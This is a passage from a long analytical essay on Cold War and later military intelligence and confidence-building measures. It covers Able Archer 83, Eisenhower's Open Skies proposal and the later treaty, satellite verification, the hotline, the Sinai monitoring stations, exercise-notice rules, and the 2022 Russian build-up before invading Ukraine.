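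Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, gave three accounts that are hard to reconcile. He told the board that he could not remember hearing anything about Able Archer or the Soviet reaction while he was in office. In 2009 he told Jones that the Soviet reaction had been on Reagan's mind during a trip to Asia from 8 to 14 November, and that he and Reagan had discussed it several times. In a third account, recorded in a 1988 memorandum, he said that he had often told Reagan about Gordievsky's reports in 1983 and 1984, but that Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid in ways "we could not let bother us" or faking fear to intimidate him.

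The diary is better evidence than any of these accounts, since Reagan wrote it at the time and McFarlane spoke years later. It supports the 1988 version in that Reagan thought the Soviets paranoid, but it contradicts the claim that he meant to ignore this, since it shows that he wanted to reassure them. His view was still unsettled. He later asked Arthur Hartman, his ambassador in Moscow, whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or whether their "huffing and puffing" was propaganda.

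On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave a televised speech that called for dialogue with the Soviet Union and for reducing the risk of war. The political scientist Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) treats the speech as a turning point in his policy and Able Archer as one of the causes. Soviet fear could have influenced the speech through Jack Matlock, the White House's Soviet specialist, who helped to write it. On 13 December 1983 he had sent McFarlane an American academic's report that fear of war seemed to affect the Soviet elite as well as ordinary people.

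But Reagan had begun looking for a dialogue with the Soviet Union before Able Archer, and had met its ambassador privately in February 1983. By January 1984 the first new missiles were in Europe, so he could offer talks without seeming to back down on deploying them. He also faced an election that November. Evidence of Soviet fear probably gave him another reason to pursue a policy he already favoured, and it may have made him more careful to say that he did not want war.

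Casey's memorandum in June had a clearer effect on Reagan, who called the events it described "really scary", according to McFarlane. McFarlane himself found it hard to believe that the Soviets could fear an American attack, because he knew the idea was preposterous. The board criticised this kind of mirror-imaging. Five days before Casey sent the memorandum, Reagan had written in his diary that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat", and that he wanted to meet the new Soviet leader, Konstantin Chernenko, face to face.

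Reagan recognised the fear but could not easily relieve it. In early 1984 he sent a personal envoy to Moscow with a message for Chernenko, but the envoy could not get into the Kremlin. In March and April, after Reagan's conciliatory speech, Soviet forces held an exceptionally large rehearsal for nuclear war, sending about 23 ballistic missile submarines to sea and launching 33 missiles. The board thought the main reason the fear faded later that year was probably that the expected attack never came. It also pointed to the removal of Ogarkov and the death of Ustinov, two of the leaders most suspicious of the United States.

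Some American officials considered changing their exercises. In March 1984 Herbert Meyer, a senior CIA official, circulated a memorandum showing that some thought it wise to warn Moscow of future nuclear exercises. Colin Powell, then military assistant to the defence secretary, cautioned that another exercise, Night Train 84, could show resolve but could also make it look as if the United States intended to use nuclear weapons.

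These warnings do not seem to have changed US practice generally, since in 1990 the board was still recommending a review of how the United States managed its exercises. The NATO allies had less chance to adjust their own exercises, because Washington removed every reference to Able Archer and the Soviet reaction to it from the version of the May 1984 estimate that it gave them.

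## Open Skies, exercise notices and hotlines

In most of the episodes so far, one government watched another without its permission. But rivals have also agreed to be watched, or at least to explain themselves. A confidence-building measure is an agreed practice, such as giving notice of exercises, that lets each side check that the other is not preparing an attack. Unlike arms control, it does not limit weapons. President Eisenhower made the first ambitious proposal of this kind in 1955, and Khrushchev rejected it the same day.

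### Eisenhower's offer at Geneva

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva with the Soviet Union, Britain and France, Eisenhower proposed that the two superpowers exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory and take photographs. The proposal became known as Open Skies. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records how the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, explained the reasoning to colleagues a week later. He believed that no state would start a nuclear war unless it was certain of escaping a devastating reply, so a plan that made surprise attack impossible could prevent nuclear war. Senator William Knowland worried that the plan could instead enable a surprise attack, with hundreds of Soviet aircraft on "peaceful" flights dropping nuclear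 bombs on the United States at the same moment. Dulles answered that the plan might need relatively few aircraft.

The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, promised to study the offer. Khrushchev spoke to Eisenhower at the buffet afterwards and was "100 percent negative", according to Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*. Khrushchev said the flights would merely confirm the fragmentary information the two intelligence services already had, and would leave armaments as they were. Eisenhower suggested to Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that he would have given a great many rubles during the war for good photographs of enemy positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said this was true in wartime. They had a point, since a photograph that reassures a government afraid of attack is equally useful to one planning an attack.

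In May, Moscow had proposed its own inspection plan, which would have placed inspectors at ports, railway junctions and airfields to detect armies moving forward, the kind of warning the Soviet Union had needed in 1941. Eisenhower thought the plan would take too many inspectors, but told Khrushchev he would accept it if Khrushchev accepted the flights. Khrushchev did not reply. The next day he complained of people who sought a propaganda advantage by making proposals they knew the other side would refuse.

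This suspicion was partly fair. *Open Skies*, a study of the 1955 proposal and its later revival, describes the offer as both a test of how serious Moscow was about disarmament and an attempt to reduce Soviet secrecy. The United States also badly needed photographs of the Soviet Union, Hutcheson (2001) writes in *Entry into Force of the Treaty on Open Skies*, and was already preparing to take them without permission, which Eisenhower knew would be provocative. He preferred to get them by agreement.

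Open Skies offered both sides equal terms, but Washington would have learned more from it than Moscow. American society was so open that Soviet officers could already learn a good deal from published sources. Suppose Moscow knew the positions of 80 out of 100 important American sites, while Washington knew 20 out of 100 Soviet ones. A complete exchange would have given Moscow 20 new positions and Washington 80.

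The Soviet Union was also the weaker side. In *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*, Khrushchev's son Sergei recalls that Western leaders took Moscow's refusal of Open Skies as a sign that it was hiding something very dangerous. "The Soviets' secret was that they had nothing to hide," he writes. His father feared that the West might be tempted to strike if it learned how weak the Soviet Union was. Eisenhower had also given Khrushchev a brochure with aerial photographs so sharp that one showed a man reading a newspaper in his yard. Eisenhower presumably meant to promote the scheme, but the photographs convinced Khrushchev that he must keep American aircraft out.

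Sergei Khrushchev was writing decades later and defending his father's memory, but his explanation fits the missile bluff of 1957 to 1961. It also fits the bargaining example, in which a weak challenger has a reason to resist inspection. Bulganin sent formal objections in September 1955. According to a chronology in ICAAD's online archive of nuclear documents, the United States then offered to extend the inspections to its overseas bases, and Moscow refused again.

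### How satellites became acceptable

Eisenhower sent the first U-2 over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956. Khrushchev's son writes that his father mainly worried that it might carry an atomic bomb. Soviet aircraft designers assured Khrushchev that a plane built to fly that high could lift little more than a camera.

Khrushchev still regarded the flights as aggression. On 15 May 1960, two weeks after Soviet missiles shot down Gary Powers's U-2, he met the French president, Charles de Gaulle, before a summit in Paris. The Wilson Center's *Transcript of the Conversation between N.S. Khrushchev and the President* (1960) shows de Gaulle arguing that two countries armed with nuclear weapons would inevitably want the fullest possible information about each other, and that espionage was "even necessary". Khrushchev replied that everyone gathered intelligence but that there were limits, and that ambassadors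 could report what they saw. He added that the Americans had threatened nuclear war if Soviet aircraft appeared over the United States, yet claimed the right to fly over Soviet territory.

Satellites removed this asymmetry. Vernon Walters, an American officer, points out in his eyewitness account of the Paris summit, published by the CIA, that Soviet satellites had already passed over the United States. War on the Rocks recounts that by 1962 both superpowers had photographic satellites, each knew the other did, and neither seriously protested. At the United Nations that year, Soviet diplomats did propose a ban on spying from space, but they dropped the demand in 1963, when their own satellites were working. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 established that no state could claim sovereignty over space.

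A satellite carried no pilot to capture and did not enter a country's airspace, so a government could ignore it without looking weak. The Soviet Union was also becoming less vulnerable. An attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each launcher whose position it knew would have had a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of destroying all four ICBM launchers the Soviet Union had in mid-1961. Against 100 launchers, the chance would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. By 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly 1,500, as well as missiles on submarines. The United States could no longer use photographs of Soviet silos to disarm the country, and the photographs now showed strength that Soviet leaders were happy for it to see.

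In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, and an Interim Agreement that froze the number of offensive launchers. Both provided for each side to check compliance using "national technical means of verification", a phrase for its own intelligence equipment, chiefly satellites. Article XII of the ABM Treaty (text held by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) and Article V of the Interim Agreement (reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation, 2021) committed each side not to interfere with the other's national technical means. Both sides also promised not to hide things deliberately to impede verification.

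The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* traces the ban on interference to talks in Helsinki in 1970, when Soviet negotiators indicated they wanted to protect their own satellites. The two sides implicitly agreed that neither would interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately conceal things from it. A commentary in the CIA's files calls the outcome surprising, because the Russians had disparaged Open Skies as "legalized espionage" and then accepted a much more powerful form of it. But the ban protected only means of monitoring consistent with international law, which included satellites but not spy planes in another country's airspace. Moscow could therefore accept satellite surveillance without condoning spy flights.

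The vague wording also helped the American government, which kept its satellites secret. In May 1969 the head of NASA, Thomas Paine, had proposed a separate, openly acknowledged satellite system just for checking treaties. It would have let the United States accuse Moscow of a violation without exposing its best cameras. The government did not adopt his idea. Officials argued throughout the 1960s and most of the 1970s over whether to admit that the satellites existed (National Security Archive, 2007), and President Carter acknowledged them in 1978.

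The negotiators could limit only what satellites could check. American diplomats considered a ban on testing missiles with several independently aimed warheads, known as MIRVs. But American reconnaissance satellites also released several film capsules that returned to Earth. Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that ran the satellites, reported that no combination of timing, weight and speed reliably distinguished a film capsule from a warhead. The 1972 agreements did not limit MIRVs, though this was probably due more to the American armed forces wanting to deploy them than to the difficulty of checking a ban. Some negotiators expected too much of the satellites' cameras, and one officer from Allen's agency wrote that a colleague needed to "temper the optimism" of the others.

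The agreements also made satellite reconnaissance harder to cut. Early in 1969 the Nixon administration cancelled HEXAGON, a satellite designed to photograph large areas in detail. It reversed the decision after Roland Inlow, a CIA officer, showed that the American proposals for limiting arms depended on the satellite.

### The hotline and the rules at sea

A photograph can show that aircraft have taken off but not why. The hotline, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963, was meant to let leaders explain such moves before the other side drew its own conclusions. Its two teleprinter links carried text, not voice. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other time to translate carefully and think before replying.

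The hotline first proved useful during the Six-Day War of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, apparently by mistake, and the US Navy sent aircraft from a carrier towards the scene. Soviet ships in the Mediterranean could see the aircraft leave and might have thought the United States was joining the war. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Kosygin could not verify this straight away, but an attack on Egypt would soon have exposed a lie, so Johnson had little to gain from telling one.

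The hotline works only if somebody realises there is something to explain. It was no use during Able Archer 83 because nobody in Washington knew how alarmed Moscow was.

American and Soviet warships needed rules for close encounters, because a captain who saw a missile launcher turn towards him had only seconds to decide whether the threat was real. Crews shadowed each other closely, aimed guns at each other and flew mock attacks. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet warships on successive days in the Sea of Japan. In the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972, both governments told their commanders to keep clear of the other side's ships and not to simulate attacks on them. They also agreed on signals for announcing manoeuvres and on yearly meetings where naval officers could discuss recent complaints without involving politicians.

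The rule against mock attacks made signs of a real attack more informative. If crews aim their weapons at each other every day, a captain learns very little from seeing a launcher turn, and he may ignore a real threat or fire at a harmless movement. Once both navies stop, he will rarely see a launcher turn and has better reason to take it seriously when he does. But the agreement applied only on and over the high seas. It did not cover the mock bombing run that American aircraft made over the island of Zeleny in 1983, or an incident in 1988 in which Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships inside waters that Moscow claimed off Crimea. It also did little to restrict the hunting of submerged submarines, which had been so dangerous in 1962.

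### American watch stations in Sinai

Israel and Egypt had a harder problem after the 1973 war. In the second disengagement agreement, signed in September 1975, Israel agreed to withdraw from the Mitla and Giddi passes, the main routes through western Sinai. If Egypt had then moved an army into the passes, Israel would have lost both its defensive position and much of its warning time. Egypt also had reason to worry that Israeli forces would return through the passes.

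The United States offered to station monitors between Israel and Egypt. From early 1976, American civilians ran three watch stations near the passes and several fields of unattended sensors that could detect people and vehicles. If armed forces moved into the passes, the Americans had to report it to Israel, Egypt and the United Nations at the same time. Israel kept its own early-warning station in the area and Egypt received one, and the Americans checked that each side used its station only for early warning. Reconnaissance aircraft also monitored the two armies' positions.

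In October 1973 Israeli leaders had been reassured when their devices picked up nothing, though the devices may have been off. In Sinai, both sides knew where the stations were and that they were working, so the absence of a report was evidence that no army had entered the passes. Any report of movement came from Americans, who had less reason than either army to exaggerate.

The stations operated until Israel began its withdrawal from the rest of Sinai under the peace treaty of 1979. They probably made it easier to reach a bargain that both governments wanted, because Israel might not have left the passes without some replacement for the warning it got from them. But they don't deserve credit for the peace itself, since Sadat wanted a settlement and American support, and another war would have badly hurt Egypt.

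### From voluntary notice to compulsory inspection

Armies in the rest of Europe exercised near each other every year. Thirty-five states, including the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union, signed the Helsinki Final Act in August 1975, which asked them to announce large manoeuvres in advance. In September 1986 a conference in Stockholm replaced these rules with stricter ones.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
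|---|---|---|
| Exercises that needed notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | A 250 km strip along the western border | Everything west of the Urals |
| Foreign observers | If the host chose to invite them | Required at 17,000 troops |
| Inspection on demand | None | Yes, with entry within 36 hours |

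The lower threshold covered many more exercises, and the longer notice made a sudden build-up easier to recognise. But under the voluntary Helsinki rules, governments had to take each other's word for what a notice said. In September 1981, while Poland was in political turmoil, the Soviet Union announced a huge exercise, Zapad-81, without saying how many troops were taking part. The United States objected but had no right to send anyone to count them.

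At Stockholm, governments agreed to admit inspectors for up to 48 hours if another member doubted their account of an exercise. A state could limit inspections to three a year and keep inspectors out of sensitive installations, but it could not refuse a valid request.

This changed what a refusal would mean. Suppose, as in the earlier example from 1973, that 1 exercise in 50 conceals an attack, and that an attacker always keeps inspectors out. If inspection is voluntary, a secretive but peaceful government may also refuse, say 80% of the time. A refusal then raises the chance of an attack only from 2% to about 2.5%:

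0.02 / (0.02 + 0.8 × 0.98) ≈ 0.025

If inspection is compulsory and peaceful governments refuse only 2% of the time, a refusal raises the chance to about 50%:

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 0.51

Peaceful governments also gain, because they can now easily distinguish themselves from an attacker. Under the old rules, a nervous neighbour had no good way to tell the difference.

The Soviet Union had resisted such inspections for decades. Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, came to Stockholm in August 1986 to announce that Moscow would accept them, and a year later American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Because Mikhail Gorbachev had made openness part of his policy, it is difficult to say how much the inspections reduced suspicion and how much they reflected a Soviet leadership that had already become less suspicious.

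The rules also left gaps. They counted soldiers and tanks in the field, so commanders could rehearse nuclear war in a command-post exercise without reaching any threshold. If commanders sprang an exercise on their own troops, their government had to announce it only once the troops began to move. The Vienna Document, adopted in 1990 and later revised, lowered the thresholds and entitled any state to an explanation of unusual military activity within 48 hours of asking, but it kept the exemption from advance notice for surprise exercises.

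### The Open Skies Treaty

President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's proposal in May 1989, this time for all the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Gorbachev agreed to negotiate, but his government would not open all of its territory. Hutcheson, a US Navy commander who helped work out the treaty's flight procedures, reports that the Soviets relented only after hardliners failed to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991. By the time the members signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, the Soviet Union no longer existed. The treaty came into force in January 2002 and eventually had 34 members.

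Hungary and Romania had quarrelled for decades over Transylvania, which Hungary lost to Romania after the First World War, and over Romania's treatment of the Hungarians there. When the wider Open Skies talks stalled in Budapest in 1990, the two governments went ahead without Moscow and turned the draft into their own agreement, which they signed in May 1991. Each could make four flights a year over the other, of up to four hours or 1,680 kilometres. The aircraft had to stay above 3,000 metres while taking photographs, which limited the detail to about the level of the later treaty. They carried two identical cameras side by side so that each government could take home original film and did not have to trust the other to make an honest copy.

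Under the wider treaty, each state had to accept a yearly quota of flights based roughly on its size, and could make as many as it accepted. The quota was 42 for the United States and Russia, and two or four for the smallest countries. The observed state could not refuse a flight or keep it away from a military base, and could change the route only for safety. According to the Congressional Research Service, it received 72 hours' notice that a team was coming but learned the route only after the team arrived. Bell and Wier (2019), in *Open Skies Treaty*, put the notice of the route at 24 hours, which left little time to move an armoured division out of sight.

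The negotiators restricted what the sensors could record. Cameras could show details no smaller than 30 centimetres, infrared scanners 50 centimetres, and radar 3 metres. At 30 centimetres, an analyst can tell a tank from a truck but cannot identify the model of tank. This was enough for a country that feared invasion to find and count large forces, but it revealed little about how to defeat a particular weapon. The treaty also banned data links from the aircraft to the ground, so the images came too late to guide an attack on moving targets.

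Other rules addressed the suspicion that observers might cheat. The host country's specialists could inspect the aircraft before a flight, and its personnel flew on board to check that the crew kept to the agreed plan. The host could also insist that the observers use one of its own aircraft, an option the Soviet Union had demanded. Both countries received the images, and every other member could buy copies. This mattered to countries without satellites, because they no longer had to rely on what Washington or Moscow chose to show them.

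### Flights, disputes and withdrawals

Members managed the Open Skies treaty through the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in Vienna. The OSCE's *Open Skies* (2012) counted 836 flights by the end of 2011. By January 2020 the total had passed 1,500, according to Michaelsen's *An Assessment of the Open Skies Treaty* (2020). About 500 of these flights were by the United States and its allies over Russia. The United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States.

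The worst disputes concerned Russian restrictions. In 2014, Poland flew a zigzag course over Kaliningrad, a small and heavily armed Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and disrupted civilian air traffic. Russia then limited flights there to 500 kilometres, although the treaty contained no such limit. Russia also kept aircraft away from its border with South Ossetia and Abkhazia. The treaty barred flights within 10 kilometres of a non-member state, and Russia recognised the two regions as independent states. Most governments considered them part of Georgia, which was a member. Allowing the flights would have weakened Russia's claim about Georgia's borders, so better rules for aircraft could not settle the dispute.

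The United States responded by restricting Russian flights over its Pacific Fleet in Hawaii and its missile interceptors in Alaska. In 2018 the dispute between Russia and Georgia kept the members from agreeing on a regular schedule of flights. Some American officials also feared that new Russian digital cameras would collect too much. Bell and Wier, who wanted to keep the treaty, reply that the US government had examined the cameras and found them within the limits. They add that many critics held two views that are hard to reconcile, that commercial satellite images made the flights unnecessary and that less detailed pictures from a Russian aircraft were dangerous.

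In May 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, citing Russian violations, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 November. Russia said it had not received adequate guarantees that the remaining members wouldn't pass their images to Washington. It left on 18 December 2021, by which time it was massing troops near Ukraine. The treaty continued among the other members, but they could no longer use it to fly over Russia.

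### Who can be reassured

Supporters of such measures claim they make war less likely by reducing fear and making surprise more difficult. Hutcheson goes further and credits arms control and confidence-building with helping Soviet reformers move Moscow away from confrontation. He considers the Hungarian and Romanian flights a great success. Sceptics reply that the measures work only between states already willing to be reassured. Hungary and Romania had new governments that wanted to join Western institutions and needed to show they could get along with their neighbours, so they might have stayed at peace without the flights.

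The history of Open Skies supports the sceptics, because the flights were easiest to arrange when there was least to fear. Moscow rejected the idea when it felt weak and threatened, accepted it after the Cold War, and left when relations had broken down. Several other agreements do not fit this pattern. American and Soviet leaders set up the hotline less than a year after the Cuban crisis, and agreed on rules for their navies while they were supporting opposite sides in Vietnam. Israel and Egypt accepted the Sinai stations less than two years after a major war. In each case the two governments had little trust in each other, but both feared a war that neither wanted to start. The superpowers were probably in this position for most of the Cold War.

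The other main objection is that satellites make the flights less useful. The Congressional Research Service notes that even in 1992, most analysts expected the United States to learn little from the flights that it could not learn from its satellites. The OSCE conceded that better satellite images were making the flights "less and less viable", though aircraft could fly below clouds. By 2019, a government or newspaper could buy sharp pictures of almost any base in the world.

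This argument was strong against the flights as a way for Washington to collect intelligence, but weaker against their use as shared evidence. Satellite owners can withhold their images, and other governments may suspect them of selecting or altering the ones they release. Russia and its neighbours each received the same certified film from a treaty flight, and Russian personnel were aboard when it was taken. In early 2014, when Russia seized Crimea, the United States and its allies used more than ten flights over Ukraine and Russia to photograph Russian forces. They could show each other the pictures without exposing secret satellites. But the pictures did not stop Russia from supporting a war in eastern Ukraine that spring.

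### The build-up of 2021 and 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 tested what transparency can do against a government that has decided to attack. The preparations were about as visible as those of any modern war. From autumn 2021, commercial satellites photographed Russian camps and vehicle parks, and newspapers printed the pictures. American officials released intelligence they would normally have kept secret, including a December estimate that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. By 18 February they estimated the force in and around Ukraine at 169,000 to 190,000.

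Governments also used the agreed procedures. Earlier that month, Ukraine had formally asked Russia under the Vienna Document to explain its unusual military activity. Russia gave no adequate answer within the 48 hours allowed and stayed away from the meeting Ukraine then requested. It maintained that its exercise with Belarus fell below the thresholds for notice, although NATO expected some 30,000 Russian troops there. The arithmetic of inspections suggests that this evasion was itself a warning.

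Some well-informed governments still misjudged Russian intentions. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March that the Americans had been right, while French analysts had thought Russia would lose so much by conquering Ukraine that it would choose another option. Israeli analysts had reasoned about Sadat in much the same way in 1973. Open Skies flights would not have corrected the French mistake, because the French had seen the troops but doubted that Russia would use them to invade.

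Early warning helped Western governments prepare sanctions and send Ukraine anti-tank weapons, and it made Russian pretexts for the invasion less believable. The Ukrainians moved some aircraft and air defences shortly before the attack. But President Vladimir Putin attacked even though he had known for months that Washington had seen his preparations. Unlike Sadat in 1973, Putin seems to have thought he could win without much surprise, and the United States had said publicly that it would not send troops to fight for Ukraine.

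Hutcheson had conceded in 2001 that no confidence-building measure can restrain a country determined to commit aggression. The invasion is therefore strong evidence against the claim that being watched is enough to deter an attacker. It is much weaker evidence against agreements like the hotline, which are meant to prevent wars that neither side wants. Such wars are hard to count when they are averted, because they leave little evidence.

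Putin might have judged the invasion of Ukraine too costly if he had known how hard the Ukrainians would fight. Russian leaders apparently expected the government in Kyiv to collapse within days, and many American officials also expected the city to fall quickly. Russia had good satellites and had had years of treaty flights over Ukraine, but photographs could not show how willing Ukrainians were to resist.

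## What separates the cases that calmed from those that alarmed

Better knowledge of an adversary does not always make war less likely. American officials watched for months as Russia prepared to invade Ukraine and could not stop it. In November 1983, an American general who had seen only part of a Soviet nuclear alert may have helped keep the peace by not responding. Something else must separate the cases in which better knowledge helped from those in which it did not.

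| | Missile gap, 1961 | Cuba, 1962 | Yom Kippur War, 1973 | RYAN, 1981–91 | Able Archer, 1983 | Open Skies and similar agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was watching | United States | United States | Israel | Soviet Union | Each side | Both sides, by consent |
| Knowledge of capability | Good by September | Good on long-range missiles, poor on troops and tactical weapons | Good | Detailed, but overrated the Pershing II | Partial in NATO | Good for large forces |
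| Knowledge of intention | Poor | Wrong until the photographs | Wrong until the last day | Wrong | Uncertain on both sides | Indirect, from whether a state kept the rules |
| Knowledge of the other side's beliefs and fears | Poor | Mixed | Poor | Poor | Poor in Washington, better in London | Better, since negotiators stated their worries |
| Did the other side know what the watcher had concluded? | Yes, after Gilpatric's speech | Not for six days, then yes | Only hours before the war | London did; Washington doubted it | No | Usually |
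| What the watcher did | Held firm over Berlin and exposed the bluff | Blockaded Cuba, then bargained | Mobilised hours before the attack | Looked for more signs of attack | Soviet forces raised their alert; NATO did not respond | Inspected, gave notice, explained |
| Effect on the risk of war | Lower over Berlin, perhaps higher over Cuba (weak evidence) | Probably lower (moderate) | War came; earlier warning might have delayed it (moderate) | Probably higher (weak) | Briefly higher (disputed) | Lower where neither side wanted war (moderate for the hotline and Sinai, weak for flights) |

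The bottom row is the least certain, because it compares what happened with what might have happened instead.

### Accuracy

If accuracy decided the outcome, correct intelligence would calm governments and mistaken intelligence would alarm them. RYAN fits this pattern well, since Soviet officers were looking for an attack that nobody was planning. So does the missile gap before 1961, when Americans feared a Soviet force that barely existed.

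Able Archer is the best case against this explanation, because fuller knowledge of the Soviet preparations could have made Perroots more likely to put American aircraft on alert. The end of the missile gap also fits it poorly, because announcing the correct count of Soviet missiles probably made Khrushchev more eager to put missiles in Cuba.

Perroots would also have needed to know that the Soviets were afraid, so his information would have been incomplete rather than inaccurate. But defending the claim this way changes it to one about complete knowledge. The six cases can't test that claim, because no government had complete knowledge in any of them.

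Governments can also have too much accurate information. In *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999), political scientists Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord examined seven crises, from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969. Neither side wanted war in any of them, but four ended in war. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, Finel and Lord found that transparency often made the crisis worse, though its effect on the First World War was unclear. In one case, a lack of transparency seems to have helped ease tensions.

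Their main example of an open society is Israel before the war of June 1967. The Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could follow Israel's press and its domestic arguments. Reporters emphasised the more belligerent statements by Israeli leaders and showed a public divided over how to respond. Nasser concluded that he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain. In 1898, when Britain and France quarrelled over the Upper Nile, newspapers in both countries emphasised threats over conciliatory remarks. The two governments avoided war because they negotiated in secret and France accepted a humiliating defeat.

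This is Wohlstetter's problem of signal and noise in another form. An open society produces many true statements that support different conclusions, and a rival can pick the ones that suit him. But the finding applies much more to a free press and open politics than to satellite photographs, which contain no political rhetoric. Finel and Lord also chose only disputes that had already become crises, so their cases can't show how often openness prevented one.

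*What you don't know can hurt you*, a statistical study of conflicts from 1982 to 1999, measures how much access governments give foreign media and argues that more open governments are less likely to start conflicts. An open government may start fewer conflicts and still confuse its rivals once a crisis begins. Lord herself considers transparency good for international politics on balance.

### Who holds the knowledge

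Intelligence might calm a conflict when a state that wants to avoid war has it, and make war more likely when an attacker has it. In 1904, Japan's intelligence about Russia made an attack look feasible. In Sinai, both sides received the American monitors' reports at the same time, so neither could use them to gain a lead.

RYAN counts against this explanation. Soviet leaders were trying to avoid being attacked, not looking for a chance to attack, yet their search for information probably sustained or increased their fear.

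The broadest statistical evidence also fits poorly. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) studied pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 to see whether having reconnaissance satellites affected their involvement in high-casualty militarised disputes, clashes in which states threaten or use force. They found that these disputes were significantly less likely if either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and especially if both did. Writing for the Lowy Institute, they say the result holds after accounting for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

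Surprisingly, an attacker's satellites also reduce the risk. Early and Gartzke argue that this is because satellites, unlike most spies, work even when everybody knows about them. A government that secretly discovers a weakness in its rival's defences has a reason to attack before the rival repairs it. If it reveals what it knows, it loses the advantage. But a weakness that both sides can see, and that the weaker side can't quickly fix, is more likely to lead to concessions. A potential attacker also knows that the target's satellites may detect its preparations.

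This argument is plausible, and the bargaining example supports it. But most of the early countries with their own reconnaissance satellites also had nuclear weapons, and statistical controls can't easily separate the effects of the two. The study also counts only disputes with many deaths. The Cuban crisis killed few people and Able Archer killed nobody, so both would count as peace under this kind of measure. The study therefore doesn't show whether satellites make such near misses more or less common.

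Early and Gartzke expected commercial satellite images to make major conventional wars even rarer. Russia invaded Ukraine after months of such images, so they don't always prevent war, although a single war can't refute a claim about probabilities.

### When being watched is dangerous

A state may refuse inspection even if it does not intend to cheat, because inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, analyse a bargain between one state that might build weapons and another that wants to check that the first has not. Inspections must be thorough enough to catch cheating, but must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

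A simplified version of their model shows how these two requirements can conflict. Suppose a secret attempt to build a weapon costs 2 and succeeds 20% of the time, and success is worth 100. The expected gain is 0.2 × 100 − 2 = 18. Keeping the deal is worth 30, and the cheater loses this if it succeeds, because the new weapon is then obvious, or if inspectors catch it trying. If they catch a failed attempt with probability p, the deal deters cheating when

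(0.2 + 0.8p) × 30 ≥ 18

which requires p to be at least 50%.

Now suppose the inspecting state gets 60 from the deal and would get 45 by attacking without information from inspections. Each extra 10 percentage points of detection also reveals more about the other side's defences, which makes attacking more valuable. If this adds 2 to the value of attacking, the deal is safe up to a detection rate of 75%, so any rate from 50% to 75% will work. If it adds 5, the deal is safe only up to 30%, which is below the 50% minimum. The two states then have no deal they can both trust, although both would be better off with one.

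Coe and Vaynman argue that this happened in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had successfully hidden weapons programmes before, so the lack of direct evidence did not reassure American analysts. They concluded, almost entirely from presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons, and the failure to settle the matter contributed to the 2003 war.

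The same trade-off helps explain which agreements succeeded. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, because those limits would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would expose its military weaknesses, while France would not rely on German promises without inspections. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

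Coe and Vaynman's theory also explains why Khrushchev rejected Open Skies in 1955, when photographs would have shown how weak he was. The theory is incomplete, because the Soviet Union accepted inspections in 1986 after a change of leader. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty about domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. If a government expected a rival to cheat but now sees signs of change, it may risk an agreement with intensive verification.

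Whether information would help an attack therefore matters more than who holds it. Israel could learn from the Sinai stations that an Egyptian army was entering the passes, but not how to defeat it. Negotiators limited the sharpness of Open Skies photographs for much the same reason.

### Knowing what the other side believes

Most of the dangerous episodes arose partly because one side misjudged, or never considered, what the other believed about it. In September 1962, American analysts assumed Khrushchev knew that Washington would not accept missiles in Cuba. American sailors thought the crew of the submarine B-59 would recognise practice depth charges as a signal. During Able Archer, few people in NATO imagined that an exercise could frighten Moscow.

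But a better second-order model does not always make a leader more cautious. After Gilpatric's speech in 1961, Khrushchev knew far better what Americans believed about his missiles, and within a year he took the risk of sending nuclear missiles to Cuba. An attacker can also use such a model to deceive. In 1973, Egypt disguised its preparations for war as an exercise because it expected the Israelis to take them for another drill.

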